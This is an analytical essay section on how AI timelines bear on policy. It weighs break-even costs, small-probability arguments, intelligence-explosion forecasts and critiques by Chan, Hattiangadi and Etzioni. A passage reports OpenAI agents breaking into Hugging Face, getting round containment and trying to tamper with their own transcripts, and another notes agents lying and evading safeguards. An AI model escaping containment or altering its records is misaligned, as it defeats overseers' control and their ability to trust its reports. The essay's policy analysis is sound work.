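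A government can also wait for a warning rather than a fixed year. A government that needs two years to hire and train inspectors loses nothing by waiting if the warning comes at least two years before the AI does. How risky it is to wait depends on how likely the warning is to come too late.

Dario Amodei's proposals face this difficulty. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises him for warning of catastrophe while proposing to start with transparency laws, which would give policymakers the evidence for stricter rules later. This two-step approach is sensible if there is time for the second step. But in March 2025 Amodei's company, Anthropic, expected powerful AI by early 2027, which would leave hardly any time to pass the stricter rules.

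When the possible harm is extinction, the recommendation can depend on how bad we judge extinction to be. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, quotes an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. At 1 in 100,000, that is $100 trillion per catastrophe averted, or $12,500 for each of the 8 billion people alive if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Many governments would consider that cheap. But if a charity can save a life for $5,000, the charity is the better use of the money unless future generations count too.

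Counting future generations usually makes the case for reducing existential risk much stronger, but a high risk can weaken it. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the more existential risk humanity faces, the less it may gain from reducing that risk. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect about four more centuries after surviving this one. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point then adds 1% of five centuries, counting this one, or five years. With a risk of 1% per century, the same reduction adds a full century. The problem disappears if the danger is temporary, for instance because a safe AGI would protect humanity from then on, but a writer who relies on that has to argue for it.

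### Preparing too much or too little

A common argument for early preparation is that being late would do far more harm than being early. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If the transformation comes only in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s has merely paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, all of which are useful anyway.

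Preparing too much also does harm. It takes money from present problems, and badly designed rules favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over startups. Rules can also hold back open-source development, which leaves power with a few companies, and hamper people who use AI for defence. Some of this harm is invisible, because nobody can count the research that a rule discouraged. If a small chance of catastrophe is always reason enough to act, it can justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

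These two accounts mostly concern different measures. A testing laboratory is still useful if AGI arrives late, but a licensing rule that kept startups out of the market for twenty years is not. Sarma and colleagues therefore divide policies into two kinds. Robust policies are worth adopting whether AI transforms society in 2030 or 2050, or through a completely different technology. For governments, these include expert staff, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. AI companies can invest in safety research and testing, and research funders can invest in better forecasts and measurements.

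Other policies depend on when AGI will arrive. Officials who impose strict safety requirements in the near future are assuming that AGI is close, and those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming that it is far away. Sarma and colleagues don't reject such policies, but they want officials to state the assumption and revisit it as evidence comes in.

Even a measure described as robust can come too late. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations would not be ready in time if the earliest credible forecasts are right. A testing institute that takes four years to build is no help against a system that arrives in two. A writer who calls a measure robust should therefore give the earliest arrival date at which it would still work.

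They also match the timing of each policy to a different kind of evidence:

| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI system shows a dangerous ability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
| Research and competitiveness | Continuously | Research programmes and training take years, and stopping and starting is wasteful |
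| Jobs and education | When effects on employment, wages or productivity appear | Governments can measure these effects and respond in proportion |

Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance are an exception to the last row. Governments need years to set up the programmes and make room in their budgets for the insurance, so they must build both before people lose their jobs, even if they activate them later. For security, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being caught unprepared would be much worse than building testing capacity too early. They treat this asymmetry with suspicion elsewhere, but here it supports a fairly cheap measure.

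#### Triggers for thinking again

In their view, officials would have to revise plans that assume AGI will arrive late if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automated more than half of AI research. The first could happen soon, since METR's trend suggests AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks between spring 2027 and early 2028. A government that needs two years to respond should therefore start before AI can complete such projects.

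Sarma and colleagues warn against tying a fixed response to such indicators. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to challenge it for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to define a threshold in advance, and when AI reaches one, they disagree about what it means. Their triggers therefore lead only to a reassessment. This avoids a foolish automatic reaction, but it lets officials reassess indefinitely without acting. A firmer version would require officials to publish a decision, with reasons, within a few months of the trigger.

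#### When a forecast changes the date

Published forecasts can also change the event they predict. Sarma and colleagues explain that predictions of early AGI attract money and talent, which may make AGI arrive sooner, while predictions of late AGI may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips improve. Chip companies adopted it as a shared target, and Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

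Publicizing an early date for powerful AI can make that date more likely, which can undermine a recommendation that depends on it. Suppose the campaign for inspections convinces investors that powerful AI is near, and this raises the chance that it arrives by 2035 by one percentage point. Suppose also that the risk is 18% if it arrives by then with inspections, and 10% if it arrives later. The campaign then causes 1% × (18% − 10%) × $10 trillion = $8 billion of expected damage, more than half of the $15 billion that inspections were expected to gain after costs. An increase of two percentage points would cause $16 billion of expected damage, more than the entire gain. Nobody knows whether one more campaign has any such effect when companies are already racing, so this is a reason to word a forecast carefully rather than to keep it secret.

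### What a 1% chance can justify

Some writers argue that the probability of early arrival hardly matters, as long as it isn't negligible. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, gives a short version for people who think the topic isn't worth discussing at all:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and it has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, let alone ten.
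2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI develops more gradually, humans could credibly lose their power bit by bit.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.

The conclusion is that AI risk urgently calls for further investigation and for precautions. Chappell, a philosopher, leaves open what the precautions should be.

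The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, so the chance of catastrophe is lower. Someone who is 95% sure that humanity would survive it might still not call herself confident. For her, the chance of extinction is 1% × 5% = 0.05%, or 4 million expected deaths among 8 billion people, which is easily enough to deserve attention. But one reader puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at 1 in 10 million, or 800 expected deaths. That reader supports some investigation and some precautions, but doesn't think more are urgently needed.

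The longest objection comes from fergusq, a commenter who works as an AI researcher and thinks the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade is far below 1%. Today's language models don't justify a higher figure, in fergusq's view, because they can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. Rapid early progress doesn't show that the goal is near, either. Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's planned computer in 1843, and no one completed a general-purpose electronic computer for another hundred years.

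Chappell replies that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of surprising progress, when a fair number of experts expect it soon, than in an average decade. Lovelace's contemporaries could reasonably have given rapid progress a small chance, even if they were 99% sure of hitting an obstacle. Another commenter, David Mathers, estimates the chance of AGI without relying on recent progress. If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the next hundred years, splitting that evenly gives each decade 2.5%. Dividing by five to get a cautious estimate for the next decade still leaves 0.5%, which he thinks is worth worrying about.

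Yarrow Bouchard objects that nobody can test such figures. If AGI hasn't arrived in ten years, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it 0.002% can both claim to have been right. This is true of any single small probability, but it is no reason to prefer the smaller figure. The forecasts in earlier sections give AGI far higher chances, such as about 20% by 2039 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Superintelligence is a harder milestone, but someone who puts it well below 1% within a decade has to explain why most of those forecasters are badly wrong, or why superintelligence would take so long after AGI.

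Thorstad objects to how arguments like Chappell's arrive at the 1%. He uses the name "nontrivial probability gambit" for answering doubts about a bold claim by giving it a small probability, without new evidence, and arguing that this is enough. Anyone can invent claims with huge stakes. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and he would give it a chance of less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Bold claims about the distant future mostly exclude each other, so most of them must be extremely improbable.

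Chappell replies in a comment that the 1% in the essay Thorstad criticises illustrated how expected value works and wasn't meant to persuade people who consider the chance negligible. Thorstad is also criticising a claim about the very distant future, and superintelligence within ten years has much more evidence behind it than the carols. His warning against using the gambit repeatedly matters more here. If a writer gives 1% to early arrival, 1% to catastrophe if that happens, and 1% to her measure preventing the catastrophe, the measure has a one-in-a-million chance of doing any good. With $10 trillion at stake, she can justify spending only $10 million on it.

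Chappell's earlier essay *X-Risk Agnosticism* has the same limit. It argues that society should invest "some societal resources" unless it can rule out a chance of disaster above about one in a million, but a single small research team could satisfy that recommendation.

Chappell's argument has most trouble with fergusq's objection about whether action would help. Even if there is a 1% chance of superintelligence, fergusq argues, nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist, and many organisations already work on the risk. The follow-up post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* calls for interventions backed by the kind of evidence used for other public policies. The claim about research is too strong, because researchers can test safety methods on today's systems and see which ones keep working on the next. But the four premises don't address whether any action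 would help, so they can't show that a particular precaution is worth taking.

In the break-even example, a 1% chance of arrival by 2035 makes inspections worth only $2 billion, a fifth of their cost. Removing the whole 20% risk would be worth $20 billion, so no precaution that costs more than that could break even. Investigation can still be worthwhile. Suppose the author's 1% estimate comes from a 10% chance that the true figure is 10% and a 90% chance that it is practically zero. A study that determined which is correct would have a 10% chance of leading to inspections that are worth $20 billion and cost $10 billion. The study is therefore worth up to 10% × ($20 billion − $10 billion) = $1 billion.

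A 1% probability supports research, tests of new systems and preparatory talks between governments much better than it supports a ban. These measures cost little, can be stopped, and may show that the 1% estimate was wrong. If the stakes were much larger than $10 trillion, a 1% probability could justify a ban too, but only for someone who is sure enough that the ban would work and would not make matters worse.

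### Can such probabilities guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write Normal Tech, don't want governments to rely on these probabilities at all. In July 2024 they accepted that a government can't wait for concrete evidence of an existential risk, since by then it may be too late. But they argued that governments also have to set priorities, and gave alien invasion as an example of a risk governments don't prepare for. They think putting a number on speculation only makes it look more rigorous. They recommend policies that make sense for a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect those restrictions to increase existential risk.

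Hickman (2024) disagrees, arguing in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, but the views in the essay are personal.

The break-even calculation lets a government use probabilities it doesn't trust very much, because it only needs to know whether the chance of arrival is above 5%. If every serious estimate lies between 8% and 60%, their unreliability doesn't affect the decision. If they run from 0.1% to 60%, the decision depends on a number that nobody can supply. A government that declines to act is also implicitly judging that the chance is too low, the measure too weak or the cost too high. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander similarly criticises people who move from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine".

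Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that mistake, since they do want governments to act. But their claim that restrictions would increase existential risk is itself a judgement about an unprecedented event. If such judgements are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they can't rule restrictions out either. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* makes a related objection to their later work, denying that governments can separate out "speculative" risks and give them low priority.

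In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) defends part of their position, although she strongly disagrees with them about the danger. She compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence because its rules have to work for people with biases and conflicts of interest. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius first estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about eighty years before scientists broadly agreed. But she fears that a government allowed to act on speculation would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well.

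She worries that these rules could prove fatal with AI, because it changes faster than scientists can study it. In a randomised trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI.

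Cotra still thinks researchers have a chance of agreeing on enough facts to justify serious technical standards in time. They no longer have to debate whether people will build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and they can study thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting round safeguards. A reader asked how large that chance is, which matters most because governments can mostly wait for the science if it is 80%, but waiting will probably mean acting too late if it is 20%.

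The two sides could agree on testing AI systems, training officials and monitoring progress, which do some good even if the risk is negligible and also produce the evidence that Cotra wants. They would disagree about a burdensome restriction that makes sense only if AGI is both close and dangerous. A writer who recommends such a restriction has to estimate how likely that is, and should say what evidence would change her mind.

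### Present harms and late arrival

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but argue that a guess about AGI, held with some probability, gradually becomes a given that constrains every other policy. They think AGI should instead be treated as an outcome that governments may promote or avoid. In their view, taking AGI as given leads people to ask how to align superintelligence instead of what kinds of AI they want and who should build them.

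This is a fair criticism of many recommendations, including the inspections above, that are meant only to make AGI safer, not to prevent or delay it. A treaty that halved the chance of AGI arriving by 2035 would halve the risk from AGI arriving by then, even if it made AGI itself no safer. The break-even method can assess such a treaty only if the writer treats the arrival date as something people can change.

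Müller and Spielkamp also object to the arithmetic. If someone multiplies a 1% chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, the result outweighs every present concern, including human rights. They add that the method favours dangers with short, simple chains of causes. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, which could in turn leave countries unable to cooperate against existential threats, but far fewer people study that possibility than study misaligned AI.

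These objections show that a calculation of expected benefit can't be the only consideration, because some people will reject a measure that violates rights whatever its expected benefit. They don't refute a calculation like the one for inspections, which counts $10 trillion of damage and leaves out future generations.

Their claim that AGI displaces other priorities concerns the downsides of a recommended measure. As evidence, they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI, which include fewer research posts on social effects than on speculative dangers. This shows where money and staff go, but not that they would otherwise have gone towards work on discrimination or data centres. If they would have, the writer should count the lost work among the downsides of her measure.

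AlgorithmWatch's work includes assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights and testing chatbots for false information about elections. This is useful whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2070 or never, so it easily passes the test for a robust policy. AI systems well short of AGI can also help attackers break into computers, displace workers and concentrate power in a few companies, and a society that handles these problems badly will be in a worse position if AGI comes later.

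Even for someone concerned only with AGI, most of the risk may come after 2030. For the invented forecaster, AGI built by 2030 contributes 2 of the 9 percentage points of overall risk, although she thinks AGI built that early would be the most dangerous. A safety programme that produces nothing until the end of 2030 can still help with the other 7 points, and one that takes until the end of 2035 can help with 4.

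There is a good argument for preparing for early AGI dates first. If AGI arrives in 2045, people can still prepare for it in 2035, when they will know more about the systems, but 2035 is too late to prepare for AGI that arrives in 2029. This argument favours early dates only when the work for later dates can wait. Research that takes fifteen years has to begin by 2030 to be ready by 2045, so the forecaster has as much reason to start it soon as to hire inspectors.

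## Assessing three published arguments

Readers can check how an argument about AI risk handles time by asking six questions:

1. What does the author predict?
2. By when?
3. On what evidence?
4. Under what conditions?
5. Does the conclusion keep those conditions?
6. Would the conclusion survive a later date?

If the argument is meant to reassure, the last question uses an earlier date instead, as in the date-removal test. The rest of this section applies the questions to an alarming paper, a sceptical reply to it, and a reassuring article from 2020, which is old enough to compare with later events.

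### Automated AI research and an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind today's AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their argument is roughly this:

1. AI systems already do much of the research work inside AI companies, and they are quickly getting better at it.
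2. Within a few years they will do most of this work, and possibly all of it.
3. If they do all of it, each generation of AI could build a better one faster, and this could cause an intelligence explosion.
4. An intelligence explosion could bring extreme risks, such as humanity losing control of AI.
5. Once an intelligence explosion begins, it will move too fast for governments to start preparing.

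Therefore, governments should urgently prepare now.

Premise 2 is the timeline premise. Its only calendar date, mid-2028, comes from "tentative extrapolations" and is for research projects that take people *months*, not for full automation. For full automation, Chan and colleagues say only "the next few years", and in a summary for their publisher, GovAI, they attribute even that possibility to "some experts". They give no date for an intelligence explosion. Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the co-authors, is a little more specific in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He thinks an AI model could train its own successor from start to finish by about May 2028, but he is confident of this only for models well behind the best.

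Summaries of the paper vary in how much of this caution they keep. Olson (2026) keeps the "if" in the headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, and Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, writes that automation "could" trigger an explosion. But the Chinese press report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, by Dong Jing, describes the feedback loop as already under way. That is true only in a weak sense. Chan and colleagues think AI does speed up AI research, but not yet by enough to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

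The paper's abstract is partly to blame for the stronger readings. It describes AI systems as "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years", while the main text predicts only "much more substantial automation" in that time.

#### How good the evidence is

The mid-2028 date comes from METR's time horizons, which Chan and colleagues take to have doubled about every three months since 2024. A slower doubling time of a little over five months would still be enough to reach that date, because going from 16 hours in March 2026 to a three-month project, or about 500 working hours, takes five doublings in 27 months.

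The word "automated" is harder to defend. These are 50% time horizons, so the trend predicts AI that completes only half of these projects, and people would still have to check which ones. The trend is also based mostly on software tasks.

The evidence for premise 1 is stronger, although much of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research work AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. That share can't keep growing at the same rate, because it would pass 100% within months, and the remaining work is probably the hardest to automate. For example, Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

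Premise 3 needs the feedback loop to overcome several obstacles:

| Obstacle | Evidence that the loop could overcome it |
|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Estimates of *r* (the returns to research effort) between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields |
| Experiments need computing power | Mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest no explosion |
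| Human-written data is running out | AI can learn from its own attempts in mathematics and coding, but perhaps not in fields such as biology |
| Some tasks are hard to automate | Theoretical models only |
| Training runs can take three months or more | No direct evidence |

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is part of the theoretical work on hard-to-automate tasks. It derives the condition under which growth becomes explosive, but that derivation doesn't show that the condition holds. Davidson and Korinek, two of the four people who wrote it, are also among the 22 authors, so its model is not independent support.

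The estimates of *r* are the best numerical evidence, but they are very uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1, where progress would fade, and in one it reaches 0.38. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to better hardware, which would make the estimates too high. Other gaps in the data could make them too low.

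Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast progress could become after full automation. On their average figures, every doubling in the quality of AI software makes progress 31% faster, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, about the current rate. The pace of progress has then increased tenfold after roughly nine doublings, which take

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

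At that point AI would make a year's progress, at today's pace, in about five weeks.

This result depends heavily on *r*, which is about 1.4 in the calculation. If *r* were 1.1, a value inside all three intervals, each doubling would speed up progress by only 7%, and a tenfold speedup would take five years. The 17 months also begin only when AI has automated *all* AI research. Even if that happened in mid-2028, it would be the end of 2029 before a year's progress took five weeks.

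Specialist opinion is as unsettled as the numbers. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or level off as AI does more of the research. New data may not settle this, because people who disagree also make different assumptions about how AI research works.

#### Whether the conclusion keeps the conditions

For the most part it does. Chan and colleagues make the tenfold acceleration conditional on *r* staying at the estimated level and no other bottleneck appearing. They describe the evidence as preliminary and partly indirect, and they list ways the harm might be smaller than they fear. For example, AI could become superhuman in mathematics long before it does in everything else, or it could speed up safety research as well.

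Their recommendations suit this uncertainty fairly well. They want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does and how fast the AI is improving. Such a rule would impose little burden, provide evidence about premises 2 and 3, and be useful even if progress turns out to be slow. They also want governments to prepare options for slowing or pausing automated research, and to use them when evidence of danger appears. They warn that a government could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing down every company except one it favours.

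Chan and colleagues ask heads of government to treat an intelligence explosion as an urgent priority, but don't estimate how likely one is, or how likely full automation is by any date. A government can adopt a reporting rule without these estimates, but it needs them to decide whether to limit how much AI may improve in a year, because such a limit could delay new medicines and would be justified only if the danger were fairly likely.

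If full automation didn't come until 2090, premise 2 would be false and the argument would no longer be urgent. Premises 3 and 4 would still form a conditional argument about what happens if AI ever automates AI research. Chan and colleagues note that legal safeguards can take years to establish, so if full automation came as early as 2027, much of what they recommend would be too late.

### From "nobody knows how" to "minuscule"

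Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, reply to the paper in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. The six researchers think the expectation of AGI soon is "baseless". They use p(doom), a common abbreviation for the probability of catastrophe from AI, and argue as follows:

1. The case for a significant p(doom) rests on the expectation that companies will soon build AGI.
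2. Nobody knows how to build AGI, so nobody can give a precise roadmap.
3. There is no evidence that AI systems will work out how to build it on their own.
4. So the claim that AGI will arrive soon is pure speculation.

Therefore, any rational estimate of p(doom) is minuscule.

Hattiangadi and colleagues target a stronger claim than the one Chan and colleagues make, because they attribute to Chan and colleagues a prediction that AI research "will be fully automated by 2028". Several of their criticisms also apply to the weaker claim. Chan and colleagues don't specify exactly what AI research has to achieve to produce an intelligence explosion, and admit in a note that this is tricky. Hattiangadi and colleagues add an obstacle that Chan and colleagues don't discuss, which is that AGI might require new breakthroughs in cognitive science, and more computing power or more automated programmers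 might not produce them.

Premise 3 is too strong. The argument for it is that if people can't build machines more intelligent than themselves, there is no reason to think the machines they build could do so. But AI systems already find things that their developers didn't know. Chan and colleagues cite systems that produced better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and others that sometimes predict more accurately which research ideas will work. These examples are some evidence that AI could invent AGI, though weak evidence because both are narrow.

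#### The missing deadline

Hattiangadi and colleagues begin with warnings that AGI will arrive "by the end of this decade" and might destroy humanity. Premises 1 to 4 are also about AGI arriving soon, but the conclusion is about *any* estimate of p(doom), with no deadline, so it also covers AGI built in 2050. Their argument denies the antecedent, since it gives no reason to think that AGI built then would be safe or that nobody will ever build it.

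The invented forecaster from the first section shows how much the deadline matters. Her overall risk was 9%, and AGI arriving by 2030 contributed 2 percentage points of that. Suppose Hattiangadi and colleagues convince her that AGI by 2030 is impossible. She scales up her other arrival probabilities, which total 90%, to make 100%. If her conditional risks stay the same, her overall risk becomes 7 ÷ 0.9, or about 7.8%.

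#### Not shown to be near, so very improbable?

Even with a deadline of 2030, the argument's last step would fail, because someone can be highly uncertain about a claim without considering it almost impossible. Hattiangadi and colleagues call the claim that AGI is near "highly uncertain", then "pure speculation", and then conclude that p(doom) is "vanishingly slim".

The same reasoning would equally support the opposite conclusion. Nobody can give a precise account of why AGI must take longer than ten years, so if claims without a precise account deserved a minuscule probability, "AGI will not arrive within ten years" would deserve one too. But AGI will either arrive within ten years or it won't, so the two claims can't both be extremely improbable.

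A lack of evidence does count against a claim when the evidence should have turned up by now if the claim were true. If someone reports an elephant in the garden and nobody can see one, there is no elephant. How much the lack of a precise roadmap counts against AGI by 2035 depends on how likely it is that somebody would already have one if AGI were going to arrive by then. The forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance. For the missing roadmap to reduce this to 1%, she would have to be about 98% sure that somebody would already have a roadmap in 2026 if AGI were going to arrive by 2035. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance of that, her estimate falls to about 26%.

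Hattiangadi and colleagues themselves give a reason to think the missing roadmap is very weak evidence about how far away AGI is. If people knew how to achieve AGI, they write, "they would have done so already". On that view, a roadmap appears only when AGI does, so it would be missing in 2026 whether AGI was two years away or two hundred.

#### The burden of proof

Their best defence is that the burden of proof lies with the people making the prediction. AI companies profit from the belief that AGI is near, and researchers have predicted human-level AI too early since the 1950s. Chan and colleagues want new laws. It is reasonable to ask all of them for good evidence first, and to carry on as before if they don't provide it. People treat other bold predictions this way. If a company says it will cure ageing by 2030 but can't explain how, an investor doesn't give the claim a 30% chance just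 because she can't refute it.

This defence shows that nobody has to accept that AGI is near, but it doesn't show that a near AGI is very improbable. A court acquits a defendant when the prosecution fails to prove its case, which doesn't mean he is almost certainly innocent. The investor's low estimate rests on positive evidence, the many failed cures for ageing. Hattiangadi and colleagues could argue in the same way from the record of AI predictions, but they would then need to give a probability. The most cautious estimate David Mathers offered in his reply to Chappell was a 0.5% chance of AGI in the next decade. With a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrives, the overall risk is 0.1%. Some people would call that minuscule, but if the catastrophe killed everyone, it would mean 8 million expected deaths.

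Calling the probability "minuscule" is also a prediction, so it needs to be justified too. CSET warns that it may be difficult to rule out an intelligence explosion in advance, and Hattiangadi and colleagues don't identify any obstacle that would do so. They suggest there could be a conceptual bottleneck, but that possibility only makes AGI less likely to arrive soon.

The burden of proof does help them with climate change, the other subject of their article. They object to gambling on AGI to solve the climate crisis while AI's energy demand, which they expect to reach 3% of world consumption by 2030, makes the crisis worse. Anyone who wants to burn more fossil fuel now, expecting AGI to repair the damage later, is relying on AGI arriving in time and should have to show that it will. The article's complaint about the extra emissions doesn't depend on a timeline, because the data centres use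 the energy whether or not AGI arrives.

#### What the Hugging Face incident bears on

The two groups also disagree about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues argue that the incident shows AI systems can get round containment and act outside their intended environment. They point out that the agents even tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that language models have no intentions and that OpenAI is fully responsible, because it trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards, and let them run for weeks without adequate supervision.

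Both accounts can be true. Blaming OpenAI does not make the systems easier to contain, and if a leading company supervises its agents this badly, that is a reason to worry about oversight. Neither account has much bearing on when AGI will arrive.

### Etzioni's warning signs

In early 2020 Oren Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* on how to tell whether AI is about to destroy civilisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, reprinted it and answered it point by point in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*. Etzioni compares certain advances in AI to the canaries that miners took underground, which collapsed before the gas was strong enough to kill people. He argues roughly as follows:

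1. Before human-level AI arrives, at least one of several warning signs will appear.
2. None of them has appeared.
3. So human-level AI is still far away.
4. If a sign does appear, there will be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

Therefore, until a sign appears, worrying about AI that destroys civilisation is a distraction from problems such as discrimination in credit scoring.

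Etzioni predicts a sequence of events without giving dates. The timeline is in premise 4, which compares the time from the first sign to human-level AI with the time from the first sign to the end of preparation. He gives no support for either length. He does write that AI is "decades away" from the versatility of a five-year-old child, and if that were true, the first interval might well be long. But his evidence is a list of things AI couldn't do in 2020. For example, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had no answer when he told it that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on "because it is too large" and asked what to do.

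An earlier survey of his would have given him some support. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports the 80 answers he received from leading AI researchers on when superintelligence would arrive. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". The respondents have been right so far about the first 10 years. But superintelligence is a harder milestone than human-level AI, and the survey didn't ask how far in advance any warning would come.

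#### Four signs, six years later

| Sign | What has happened since 2020 |
|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | Partly happened. An automated system has generated research ideas, tested them and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop |
| Cars drive themselves as well as people do | Partly happened. Waymo sells rides in cars without a driver, but only in some cities |
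| AI does the work of a doctor | Partly happened. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, a Google system diagnosed actors playing patients more accurately than primary-care doctors did, but only by text chat |
| AI holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic | Happened. Chatbots have done this since about the end of 2022 |

Chan and colleagues describe the automated research system in the first row, and they add that workshops can have lower standards than the main conferences. The system is still well ahead of what Kokotajlo expected in 2020, when he agreed with Etzioni that AI probably wouldn't formulate its own learning problems within ten years.

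Etzioni's trophy question is a Winograd schema, a question in which the listener has to work out what a word such as "it" refers to. A reader of Kokotajlo's reply pointed out that progress on these had already been quick. The language model GPT-2 had raised the best AI score from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for humans. Another reader said that human-level scores on such a narrow test wouldn't be very impressive, because developers can train AI to pass it.

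Etzioni could cite this second comment in his defence and say that conversation turned out to be a poor warning sign. That is reasonable, but if people drop each sign as soon as it appears, they will never receive a warning. Choosing the signs more carefully beforehand would help. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone propose a method for doing so and apply it to progress towards HLMI. They describe the method as a prototype and the first detailed attempt of its kind.

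#### Is there ample time?

Etzioni looks for signs that would alert people that superintelligence is "around the corner", and promises that they will have ample time after the alert. Kokotajlo objects that these aims conflict, because a sign that appears only when AGI is close leaves little time to prepare, while one that appears decades earlier is little help in predicting when AGI will come. Etzioni recognized the first difficulty, since he rejects the full Turing test as a warning sign because it would come too late.

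Kokotajlo, writing as COVID-19 spread, gives a parallel argument about pandemics: nobody knows when the next one will come, but a local outbreak will come first, so there is no need to fund disease control until then. The flaw is that an outbreak can spread around the world in weeks, while building a public health agency takes years.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* contains a better point in Etzioni's favour. Companies have to solve limited versions of the AI safety problem before they can sell fully self-driving cars or AI doctors. Some of the preparation would then be done by the time the signs appeared, although the post leaves open whether those solutions would work for AGI.

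The first sign clearly appeared about four years ago. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so premise 4 could still be true. But the preparations Etzioni had in mind are not going especially well. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight of AI by other AI systems an unsolved problem, and say that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

His conclusion keeps one important condition, that people shouldn't worry *until* a sign appears. By that rule, they should have started preparing around the end of 2022. Having this condition makes his argument easier to check than the one by Hattiangadi and colleagues, who name nothing that would change their minds. But his conclusion drops another condition, that preparation is quick. It also fails if human-level AI arrives early. If it arrives in 2028, the first sign will have given about five years' warning, and people who waited for AI to formulate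 its own learning problems will have had perhaps two.

### The results

| Question | Chan and colleagues | Hattiangadi and colleagues | Etzioni |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the prediction? | AI will automate most AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion | AI catastrophe is extremely improbable | Warning signs will leave ample time to prepare |
| By when? | "A few years"; mid-2028 for months-long projects | No deadline | No date; human-level AI assumed to be decades away |
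| On what evidence? | Company data, METR's trend, uncertain estimates of *r* | Nobody has a roadmap to AGI | Things AI couldn't do in 2020 |
| Under what conditions? | Full automation and no serious bottleneck | AGI is not near | No sign has appeared, and preparation is quick |
| Does the conclusion keep them? | Mostly, but the abstract is too firm | No | It keeps the first and drops the second |
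| Does it survive another date? | With 2090, only the conditional argument does | With 2030, no | With 2028, probably not |

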